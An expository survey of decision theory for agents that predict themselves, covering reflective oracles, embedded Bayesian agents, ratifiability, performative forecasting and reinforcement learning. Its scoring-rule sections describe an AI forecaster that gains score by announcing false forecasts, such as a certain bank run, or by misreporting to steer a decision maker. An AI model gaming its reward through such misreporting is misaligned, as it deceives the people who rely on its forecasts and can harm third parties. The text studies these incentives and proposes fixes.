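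An agent that uses probabilities has the same difficulty Jeffrey had. Once it is certain that it will take the $5, it has no defined probabilities for what would follow if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant show why his remedy, a small chance of accident, is not enough. A robot might almost always turn left, and turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would expect turning right to go badly because a robot that turned right would be damaged, so it may keep turning left without having learned anything about the road on the right.

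A more promising remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent take every action occasionally, at times it cannot predict, so that it has experience of each one. It still gives misleading results when others respond to the agent's usual behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a theft on a rare, random occasion, and that theft might be profitable. The candidate could then wrongly conclude that stealing is a good policy, even though the interviewer would never hire a habitual thief.

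### Oracles that answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues deal with the problem of prediction by giving every program access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. A question consists of a program M, which must eventually stop and return 0 or 1, and a probability *p*. The oracle answers 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, and 0 if that probability is less than *p*. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules even when M itself consults the oracle.

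A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would also be wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 with probability one half, the program also returns 1 with probability one half, and the rules allow a random answer when the probability is exactly one half. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all such questions at once.

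They then use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT). The agent has a model of the world that takes an action as input and returns an outcome, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For two actions, 0 and 1, it constructs a test program E that returns 1 with probability

[u(outcome of action 1) − u(outcome of action 0) + 1] / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability greater than one half, and takes whichever action the oracle answers with. Averaged over everything uncertain in the world, that probability is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility.

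This works even when the world contains another program that predicts the agent. In the version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, suppose that Death chooses a city by running the man's program in advance, with separate random answers from the oracle. Let action 1 be going to Aleppo, and let *q* be the probability that the program chooses it. After dividing the utilities by 10, Aleppo is worth 1 − 0.5*q* and Damascus *q*, so E returns 1 with probability 1 − 0.75*q*. The oracle would always have to send the man to Damascus if this probability were below one half (*q* above two thirds), and always to Aleppo if it were above one half (*q* below two thirds). Only *q* = 2/3 is consistent. Skyrms's deliberator also stops at two thirds, but that number is a credence, whereas this program goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The program's policy is strongly ratifiable because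 both cities are equally good once Death has forecast it.

When several agents built this way play a game, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' probabilities of acting form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective for the questions they ask. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the theory does not determine which equilibrium the agents will play. The agents are in effect coordinated by the one oracle they all consult.

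In the five-and-ten problem, this agent takes the $10. With utilities of 1 and 0.5, E returns 1 with probability 0.75. The agent succeeds because the designer has supplied a model of what each action would lead to, including the one the agent will not take, whereas the logic-based agent had to work this out from a universe that already contained its own decision. Demski and Garrabrant say that most of the work in decision problems generally is separating the world into an agent and a remainder with a gap for the agent.

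### Testing rival hypotheses

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses neither the oracle nor the assumption that an agent can work out every consequence of what it knows. Its agent faces a long series of decision problems. In each one, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It competes with hypotheses, which are efficient procedures that recommend an option in each problem and predict its reward.

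The theory requires that the agent's estimates not be too high on average in the long run. It also requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, by following the hypothesis's recommendation. The agent may ignore the hypothesis between tests only if the tests yield less than it promised. Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, always takes the $5 and estimates that it will get $5. If a hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises $10, the agent must test it, even if it has a proof that the $10 would be worth nothing. Each test yields $10, so the agent has to raise its own estimate to match, and it can then avoid overestimating only by usually taking the $10.

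The agent compares the rewards that follow each choice, which can lead it to act as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, a hypothesis that recommends taking one box and predicts a reward of $1,000,000 will pass its tests if the forecaster also foresees the tests. If the forecaster knows only that the agent usually takes both boxes, the opaque box will be empty in every test and the hypothesis will fail. For games between such agents, the paper proves what game theorists call a folk theorem. Roughly, the agents can settle on any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma this includes mutual cooperation, which is not a Nash equilibrium of the single game.

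### Predicting actions and observations together

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose hypotheses include the agent itself. A standard Bayesian agent has credences about its environment and treats its actions as inputs from outside. An embedded Bayesian agent has credences about universes. Each universe, λ, assigns probabilities to the whole sequence of the agent's actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. Averaging the universes, weighted by the agent's credences, gives a mixture, ρ, with two parts. The self-model ρ(*a* | *h*) predicts the agent's next action after history *h*, and the environment model ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*) predicts the percept that follows when the agent takes action *a* after that history.

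The agent updates its credences on its own actions as well as its percepts, which matters when the agent resembles other agents. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent plays a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use the following rewards for this game.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent gives equal credence to a universe in which each player independently cooperates 90% of the time and one in which each does so 10% of the time. If it learned that it was cooperating, its credence in the first universe would rise to 90%, and it would expect the other player to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it learned that it was defecting, that probability would be 0.18. Cooperating is then worth 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 and defecting 1 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.36, so the agent cooperates, even though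 neither player's action affects the other's in either universe. A CDT agent would leave the probability at 0.5 either way, value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and defect.

Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule. Their main agent follows an embedded best response, a policy that maximises expected discounted reward when ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*) predicts the percepts. This requires ρ to give every possible history and action a positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty, because the prediction would otherwise be undefined for some actions.

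This agent plans its whole future, so it does not need its self-model to choose actions. A simpler agent looks only one step ahead. It adds the reward it expects from an action to the value of everything that would follow if it then behaved as its self-model predicts. As the self-model learns to predict these one-step improvements, the agent in effect looks further ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach full planning, but only under an extra condition on how heavily unusual actions are penalized. They find that this condition fails for the universal simplicity prior they use later. Agents that steadily lengthen their planning horizon do not need the condition.

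The results about learning also assume a grain of truth. The mixture ρ has one if, for some constant C > 0, it gives every finite history at least C times its true probability. The true probabilities are those of the true universe, which includes the agent itself. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions of its own actions and of its percepts converge to the true probabilities.

### Equilibria with a twin

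Once the predictions are nearly right, the agents' behaviour in a repeated game comes close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. This consists of a policy and a mixture ρ for each agent that meet two conditions:

- each policy is an embedded best response to that agent's own ρ;
- each agent's ρ gives every history the probability it really has, given the environment and everyone's policies.

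The approximate version is the ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. The response must still be exactly optimal, but ρ may differ from the true probabilities by up to ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The theorem assumes that every agent sees all past actions and knows its own rewards. Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents are in such an equilibrium for the rest of the game.

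In the exact version, ρ may give some actions zero probability, which leaves their predicted consequences undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore add a conditional completion, which takes the missing predictions from a sequence of distributions that give every action nonzero probability and converge to ρ.

An embedded equilibrium, without the word "subjective", replaces personal beliefs with the true universe, *v*, and a dependency distribution, *q*. Each agent's policy must be a best response when the probability of percept *e* after history *h* and action *a* is

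- *v*(*e* | *h*, *a*) if *v* gives *h* followed by *a* a positive probability;
- *q*(*e* | *h*, *a*) otherwise.

The distribution *q* describes how the agents are related. For example, if a developer requires two programs to share the same code, *q* might encode that when one departs from the expected action, the other does too. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but not vice versa. If all the agents start with the same mixture, their behaviour comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium, in which each policy earns within ε of the best available.

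Ratifiability requires U_X(X) ≥ U_X(Y). For a single round in which everyone's action is certain, an embedded equilibrium instead requires U_X(X) ≥ U_Y(Y). This is the comparison used in EDT, with the beliefs in U_Y taken from *q*. The two conditions give different results in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Test | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifiability | Fails: 2 against 3 | Passes: 1 against 0 |
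| Nash equilibrium | Fails: 2 against 3 | Passes: 1 against 0 |
| Embedded equilibrium, *q* says the twin does the same | Passes: 2 against 1 | Fails: 1 against 2 |
| Embedded equilibrium, *q* says the twin's action stays the same | Fails: 2 against 3 | Passes: 1 against 0 |

The last row shows how *q* can reproduce the older tests. Meulemans and colleagues note that every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a *q* that leaves the other agents' policies fixed. Both outcomes can also be subjective embedded equilibria if the players' beliefs support them.

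Under the exact definition, the link between the twins sustains mutual cooperation only if neither ever defects. If each cooperates 99% of the time, with independent random draws, defecting has a positive probability, so *v* rather than *q* determines what an agent should expect from it. The other player then cooperates 99% of the time whatever the agent does, so defecting earns 2.98 on average and cooperating earns 1.98.

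### How the prior decides the outcome

Whether two embedded agents learn to cooperate depends on their starting beliefs. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each starts with credence α that the other is an exact copy and credence 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool of deterministic policies.

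Every round in which the two players act alike is evidence that they are copies. Let *m* be the share of the pool, weighted by prior probability, that would have defected in every round so far. Only one policy has to fit the record if the players are copies, but two do if they are independent, so after a run of mutual defection the credence that they are copies is α / [α + (1 − α)*m*]. With these rewards, cooperating is better once that credence is more than one half. If α is 0.1 and each round of defection rules out half of the remaining pool, this happens after four rounds.

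| Rounds of mutual defection | *m* | Credence in a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.64 |

The agents defect for the first four rounds and cooperate after that. But if policies that always defect make up 20% of the pool, *m* never falls below 0.2, the credence never rises above 0.36, and the agents defect forever. Both results are ε-subjective embedded equilibria.

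Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large α. The description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives the first universe more weight. They prove that a universal prior of this kind always links the agent's policy to its environment. This is a reason to expect some similarity, but it does not show that the link will be strong enough for cooperation in a particular game.

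Cooperation does not require an agent to model itself. Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to cooperate if it does not know how its percepts arise and gives enough initial credence to an environment that copies its actions. It then wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. When agents are this uncertain about their environment, the subjective embedded equilibria and the subjective Nash equilibria are mathematically the same. The embedded agent explains more accurately why the two actions match, but it need not behave differently.

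### What the agents cannot compute

The grain of truth is hard to guarantee when several learners predict one another. Suppose the first agent's best policy is missing from the second agent's list of possibilities. Adding it changes the second agent's predictions and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. To guarantee a grain of truth, the list has to include the best policies of agents who use that same list.

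Reflective oracles make this possible. Jan Leike and colleagues used them in 2016 to construct such a list for ordinary Bayesian agents. Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to embedded agents. They also construct an alternative oracle that answers questions about the agents' shared predictive mixture. With this oracle, all the agents must have the same prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, which rules out planning over an infinite future.

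Leike's group also showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though the program may not be able to tell when it has settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses this approach to construct strategies that converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players do not know the game. These results show that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but not that a real machine could achieve it. Demski and Garrabrant object that agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power, and so know every consequence of their beliefs.

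### Actions the agent never takes

More computing power would not tell an agent what would happen if it took an action it never takes. An equilibrium requires the agent's predictions to be right only about histories that can occur. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, in a repeated game with known rewards, every subjective Nash equilibrium produces the same behaviour as some true Nash equilibrium. An ordinary Bayesian agent's mistakes about other histories therefore do little harm in such a game. This result does not hold for embedded agents, because some subjective embedded equilibria match no embedded equilibrium.

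The problem is worse when an agent also has to learn its rewards. It may believe that any departure from its present policy would be a catastrophe, and so never test that belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, and for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The same is true of subjective Nash equilibria. A Bayesian agent has some reason to explore, but the expected benefit of learning may not outweigh the loss it expects from a catastrophe.

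The agent that takes the $5 fits this description. It correctly predicts that it will take the $5 and get $5, and it believes that taking the $10 would get it nothing. Given those beliefs, taking the $5 is its best choice, and as long as it keeps taking the $5, it will observe nothing that contradicts them.

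## Is there always a ratifiable policy, and can a forecast of it be correct?

A reflective oracle can always give a consistent answer because it may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold it is compared with. A more general result about ratifiable policies also depends on randomness. Bell and colleagues prove that a Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy whenever its rewards and transitions are continuous in the policy. Continuity means that a small enough change in the agent's probabilities makes only a small change in how the rest of the world responds.

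### Why a ratifiable policy exists

The proof relies on a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. Take a closed, bounded and convex set of points, and assign to each point x a set B(x) of points from the same collection. If every B(x) is non-empty and convex, and B has no sudden gaps (a condition made exact in step 3 below), then some point belongs to its own set. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, uses the theorem for single choices, and the same steps work for policies:

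1. A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each situation. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded, and it is convex because the average of two policies is also a policy.
2. For each policy π, let B(π) contain every policy that uses only actions with the highest Q_π, the expected discounted reward when others have responded to π. B(π) is non-empty because one of finitely many actions must be best. It is convex because a mixture of two policies that use only the best actions also uses only the best actions.
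3. Suppose that policies π₁, π₂, … approach π, and that policies ρ₁, ρ₂, …, each taken from the matching set B(π₁), B(π₂), …, approach ρ. If ρ uses some action, then all the later ρs use it too, so it is a best action under all the later πs. Since Q changes continuously, it is still at least tied for best under π. So ρ belongs to B(π).
4. By Kakutani's theorem, some π belongs to B(π). It uses only actions that are best when others have responded to π, so it is strongly ratifiable.

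Only step 3 needs continuity. Q_π is continuous because rewards and transitions are, and because discounting makes the distant future count for very little.

In the version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, let *q* be the probability of going to Aleppo. B contains only the policy of always going to Aleppo when *q* is below two thirds, and only the policy of always staying when *q* is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds the cities are equally good, so B contains every policy, including the one with *q* equal to two thirds. Without mixed policies, the only options would be always going and always staying, and neither belongs to its own set.

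The theorem does not imply that the policy is good. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is two-boxing, which earns the least.

### When randomising has side effects

Skyrms suggested that ratifiable acts exist if an agent can randomise without penalty, but he called the question delicate and did not prove a theorem. Halpern takes this condition to mean that randomising has no effect of its own on the outcome, so that in any given state of the world, a mixture of two acts leads to the corresponding mixture of their outcomes. He shows that this is not quite enough, and proves that a ratifiable act exists if randomising is also not evidence of anything by itself. Under this second condition, if an agent learns that it will do X with probability α and Y otherwise, its beliefs should be a mixture, in the same proportions, of those it would have on learning that it will do X and those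 it would have on learning that it will do Y.

His example of the second condition failing has a red box and a blue box. A very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in the box he does not expect the agent to choose, so neither box is ratifiable, but tossing a fair coin is. If the predictor also puts the money in the red box whenever he expects the agent to randomise, no option is ratifiable. An agent that assumes it will toss a coin, however weighted, expects the money to be in the red box and would rather take that box outright. If it assumes it will take either box outright, it expects the money to be in the other one.

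The proof requires only part of this second condition, namely that the agent's beliefs change continuously with its action probabilities. Here the beliefs jump. An agent certain to take the red box expects to find it empty, while an agent 99.9% likely to take it expects to find it full.

Even a tiny penalty for randomising can also leave an agent with no ratifiable option. In the original Death in Damascus, where the cities are equally good and survival is worth 10, a man who assumes he will toss a fair coin expects 5 from going to either city. If tossing the coin lowers his payoff by 0.01, he would do better to pick a city, but then Death would be waiting there. Halpern describes a similar result that he and Rafael Pass proved, that rock-paper-scissors has no Nash equilibrium if randomising lowers a player's payoff by any amount.

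Halpern rejects Harper's view that cases without a ratifiable option are pathological. He argues that randomising takes mental effort, so a penalty for it is quite ordinary. He still doesn't think such cases are a serious problem for decision theory, because he agrees with Joyce that an agent should follow causal decision theory and accept any regret. They are a serious problem for anyone who thinks rational choices must be ratifiable.

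Halpern also says that the same argument shows that Skyrms's process of deliberation converges. That seems too strong, because the argument shows only that there is a point where deliberation could stop. Someone who revises their credences too quickly may never reach it, as in the earlier example.

### A forecaster with a threshold

Free randomisation does not guarantee a ratifiable policy if the forecaster reacts abruptly. Suppose that Death knows the man's exact probabilities, and goes to Damascus if the man will be there with probability at least one half and to Aleppo otherwise. Let *d* be the probability that the man stays in Damascus. Survival is worth 10 to him, death in Aleppo 5 and death in Damascus 0.

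- If *d* is at least one half, Death is in Damascus. Aleppo is worth 10 and Damascus 0, so a ratifiable policy would always go to Aleppo. But then *d* would be 0.
- If *d* is below one half, Death is in Aleppo. Damascus is worth 10 and Aleppo 5, so a ratifiable policy would always stay in Damascus. But then *d* would be 1.

So no policy passes. There is no optimal policy either, because whatever policy the man picks, another is slightly better. When *d* is below one half, he averages 10*d* + 5(1 − *d*), or 5 + 5*d*, which rises towards 7.5 as *d* approaches one half. At one half, Death changes cities and the average drops to 5.

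Harper considered a Death who goes wherever the man is more likely to be. When the cities are equally good, Harper recommended tossing a fair coin, because it gives the man an even chance of survival whatever Death does. The coin gives him that even chance here too, but this does not make it ratifiable. If the man knows that Death breaks ties by going to Damascus, he would rather go straight to Aleppo than toss the coin. When the cities are equally good, the coin is ratifiable only if Death is equally likely to go to either city in a tie. With the payoffs used here, Death would have to go to Damascus in one third of ties.

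### Forecasting from samples

Bell and colleagues think continuity holds in many realistic cases, because a forecaster will often have to estimate an agent's probabilities by running its program repeatedly. The forecaster's response then depends on the sample, and the chance of drawing any particular sample changes smoothly with the agent's probabilities.

Suppose Death runs the man's program an odd number of times and goes to Damascus if most of the runs end there. Let D be the probability that Death goes to Damascus. Damascus is then worth 10(1 − D) and Aleppo 10D + 5(1 − D), and these are equal when D is one third. The ratifiable policy is therefore the value of *d* for which Death has a one-third chance of going to Damascus.

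| Runs in Death's sample | Ratifiable probability of staying in Damascus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.387 |
| 101 | 0.479 |
| 1,001 | 0.493 |

With one run, Death matches the man's probabilities, and the ratifiable policy is the familiar one of going to Aleppo two thirds of the time. As the sample grows, the ratifiable probability of going to Aleppo moves towards one half, and a ratifiable policy exists unless Death knows the probabilities exactly.

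With sampling, there is again a ratifiable policy, but it is not optimal. It averages 6.67 whatever the sample size. Against a Death who takes 1,001 samples, a man who stays in Damascus 45% of the time averages about 7.25, because Death almost always goes to Aleppo. His policy is not ratifiable, because while Death expected him in Aleppo, he would do better still by always staying in Damascus.

### More than one ratifiable policy

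Some problems have several ratifiable policies. In an example from Bell and colleagues, two players each choose *a* or *b*. Each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. The agent's opponent draws its action independently from the same policy as the agent. If that policy chooses *a* with probability *x*, then *a* has an expected reward of 2*x* and *b* has 1 − *x*.

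| Policy | Reward for *a* | Reward for *b* | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *a* with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These three policies are the only strongly ratifiable ones. If *x* is above one third, *a* is strictly better, so a policy that sometimes chooses *b* fails. The reverse holds if *x* is below one third. The mixed policy earns less than either of the others, but it passes because an agent that expects its opponent to mix in this way can't do better by changing its own action.

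When the opponent always follows the same policy as the agent, these policies are also the symmetric Nash equilibria of the game, in which both players use the same strategy. A policy passes the test if the agent could not gain from a different action while the opponent's policy stays fixed, and a Nash equilibrium requires the same of each player. Equilibria in which the players use different strategies do not correspond to any ratifiable policy. If two identical cars meet at a narrow bridge, it would be an equilibrium for one to wait and the other to cross, but a single policy followed by both cars cannot specify which one waits.

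### Can a public forecast be correct?

So far the forecaster has kept the forecast private. If the forecaster announces it, the agent may respond in a way that makes it false. A fixed-point forecast is one that remains correct after everyone, including the agent, responds to it.

In separate papers from 1954, Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, argued that public predictions of social events can be correct even though people react to them. Simon was concerned with election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. For a yes-or-no event, let f(*p*) be the probability of the event after someone announces that its probability is *p*. An announcement of 0 cannot be too high and an announcement of 1 cannot be too low, so if f is continuous, some announcement from 0 to 1 is correct, meaning that f(*p*) = *p*. For events with more than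 two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's generalises, gives the same result.

As an example, suppose that a traffic service announces the probability *p* that a certain driver will take a bridge. Larger numbers make her expect more congestion, so she takes it with probability 0.9 − 0.6*p*. If the service announces 0.9, she takes the bridge only 36% of the time. If it then announces 0.36, she takes it 68.4% of the time. The correct announcement solves

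*p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, so 1.6*p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5625.

The service could also find this number by repeatedly announcing the behaviour that its last announcement led to. Each announcement has 60% of the previous one's error, because a change in the forecast changes her behaviour by 0.6 times as much. Whenever this factor is below 1, there is exactly one correct announcement.

A correct forecast of this kind need not describe a ratifiable policy, because the argument does not assume that the driver's response is good for her. If an agent always responds to the forecast with its best action, a correct forecast does describe a ratifiable policy, but the agent may have no reason to follow that policy rather than another. In Death in Damascus, suppose Death announces that the man will go to Aleppo with probability two thirds, and chooses his own city with the same probabilities. Both cities are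 then equally good for the man. The announcement is correct if he goes to Aleppo with probability two thirds, but he has no reason to prefer that probability to any other.

If the response to a forecast is abrupt, there may be no correct announcement. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Policy makers impose social distancing if a forecaster announces a probability above one half that there will be many infections, and otherwise they do not. There are few infections with distancing and many without it, so no announced probability is correct.

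Their remedy is to make a separate forecast for each policy, predicting many infections without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts remain true whatever the policy makers do after reading them. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else affects both the action and the outcome. It does not help someone who wants to know which action the policy makers will take, because the forecast affects that choice.

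### Choosing between correct announcements

When several announcements would be correct, accuracy does not determine which one to make. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability *p*, the probability of a run becomes

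f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of these announcements would be correct. Announcing 10% leaves the bank fairly safe, while announcing 90% probably ruins it. A newspaper that chooses which correct forecast to announce therefore also chooses how likely the bank is to fail.

How the forecaster chooses may depend on how someone rewards it. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if, when forecasts have no influence on events, the forecaster does best on average only by reporting its true beliefs. One example is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event penalises the forecaster by the square of the difference between *p* and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the event really has probability *q*, the average penalty is

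(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the error in the forecast. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is greatest when *q* is one half. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the first term, so it reports *q*. A forecaster with influence can also reduce the second by making the event more predictable.

In the bank's case, the average penalty is 0.09 for announcing 10% or 90%, and 0.24 for announcing 60%. The forecaster can do better by announcing that a run is certain. The probability of a run is then 94.6%, and the average penalty is 0.054. So the forecaster does best with a report that is false and nearly the worst possible news for the bank.

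### Why scoring rules reward small errors

The bridge has only one correct announcement, and the forecaster still has a reason not to make it.

| Announcement | Driver's actual probability | Error term | Uncertainty term | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.2461 | 0.2461 |
| 0.5455 | 0.5727 | 0.0007 | 0.2447 | 0.2455 |

If the service announces a number that is slightly too low, the driver becomes slightly more likely to take the bridge and therefore slightly easier to predict. The error term depends on the square of the error, so it is almost zero when the error is very small, while the uncertainty term changes roughly in proportion to the error. The service can therefore usually do better by announcing a number slightly different from the correct forecast.

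Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this happens with every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a case where that probability is the only correct forecast but another forecast scores better. They also show that if the scoring rule is smooth and the response function is chosen at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 the best-scoring forecast is incorrect, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown in a simpler model that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed rules that avoid this in a version of the model with audits.

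The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the error in the best-scoring report is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the report's distance from one half. In the bridge example, this limit is 0.6 × 0.0455, or about 0.027, which equals the gap between 0.5455 and 0.5727. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average error of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities. These are toy cases, so the figure is only a rough guide to the size of such errors in practice.

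A different scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes if there are only two outcomes and the strength of the influence has a known limit. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule this accurate must vary the stakes enormously. They compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error that small. When the influence is weak, the possible error is at least proportional to the strength of the influence.

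### Rewarding accuracy alone

The forecaster's announcement changes the probabilities against which it is judged, so the difference between ratifiable and optimal policies applies to the forecaster as well. Announcing that the bank will certainly suffer a run is optimal under the Brier score, but it would fail a test like ratifiability. The announcement makes the probability of a run 94.6%, and with that probability held fixed, reporting 94.6% would have scored better. Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performatively stable if it is the best report given the probabilities it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the correct ones.

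They therefore suggest training a forecaster to match the outcomes of its last forecast without rewarding it for influencing them. The traffic service did this when it kept announcing whatever the previous announcement had led to. For the bank, an initial forecast above 60% leads to 90%, and one below 60% leads to 10%. The forecaster no longer steers events towards a better score, but an arbitrary starting point can still decide whether the bank survives.

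Boeken and colleagues look for payments that would make honesty the best policy even for a forecaster who takes its influence into account. Asking for a forecast conditional on each action does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a decision maker wants some event to happen, and its probability is 50% under one action and 25% under another. If the forecaster is honest, she chooses the first action, and the forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.25. If it falsely reports 20% for the first action, she chooses the second, which is easier to predict, and the penalty falls to about 0.19. The lie goes undiscovered because she does not take the first action. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot reliably prevent this kind of misreporting when the forecast may influence the action in any way.

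If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best according to the forecast, she can instead reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for her. The forecaster then has no reason to steer her towards a worse action. But it also has no reason to report exact probabilities if inexact ones would still make the best action look best. She can correct this by adding a small reward for accuracy, provided she knows a minimum difference in value between any two actions and keeps the added reward below it.

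Another method is to estimate the uncertainty term and remove it from the penalty. This requires at least two independent outcomes under the same announcement. For a yes-or-no event with two such outcomes, the estimate that Boeken and colleagues propose reduces to multiplying the two errors together:

(*p* − first outcome) × (*p* − second outcome).

The average penalty is (*p* − *q*)², the error term alone. For the traffic service, it is zero only when the announcement is 0.5625, so announcing a slightly lower number no longer reduces the penalty. The method works better for a bridge that the driver faces every day than for a bank that can fail only once. Even if the bank's situation could be repeated, announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an average penalty of zero, so the forecaster would need some reason other than accuracy to choose among them.

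## Do learning systems settle on ratifiable policies?

Self-driving car software that learns from experience has to try different manoeuvres and keep track of how well they turn out, because it does not start out knowing how other drivers will respond to each way of driving. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning, and most of its standard methods assume that an agent's policy does not affect how the environment works. Bell and colleagues studied one large family of these methods in cases where that assumption is false. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, although nothing in its program refers to ratifiability. They also found problems in which it never settles.

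### Learning what actions are worth

A value-based agent keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as usual. After each action, it moves the estimate towards what it has just experienced. Q-learning, a widely used method, has this rule:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

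Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′.

The agent also needs a way to turn estimates into actions. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but tries another with a small probability ε. A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the "temperature". It chooses almost at random when τ is high, and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate when τ is low. In the cases that Bell and colleagues analyse, ε or τ usually falls towards zero as the agent gains experience.

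These estimates leave out the agent's policy. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the agent has one estimate for taking one box and another for taking both, and neither records what the forecaster expected at the time.

### Why the limit is ratifiable

The main theorem has two conditions:

- The agent is greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability that it takes an action with the highest estimate, or one as close to the highest as we like, approaches 1.
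- The agent's estimates are accurate in the limit, meaning that if its policy converges to π, its estimates converge to the true values Q_π.

If an agent meets both conditions and its policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every situation that the agent visits infinitely often.

To see why, take the version of Newcomb's problem where the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent one holds 5, and suppose an agent settled on taking only the opaque box. The forecaster would then fill that box almost every time. The agent would usually get 10 for taking it alone, and usually 15 when it occasionally took both. Its estimates would approach these figures, and since it favours the action with the highest estimate, it would start taking both boxes. So it cannot have settled on taking only the opaque box. The same argument applies to any policy that uses an inferior action or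 neglects a superior one.

In effect, the agent tests ratifiability by experiment. When it follows policy X and explores action Y, it learns U_X(Y), the value of Y when the forecaster expects X. It does not learn what Y would be worth if it took Y regularly. In this problem the agent can therefore converge only to taking both boxes, the policy with the lowest average reward.

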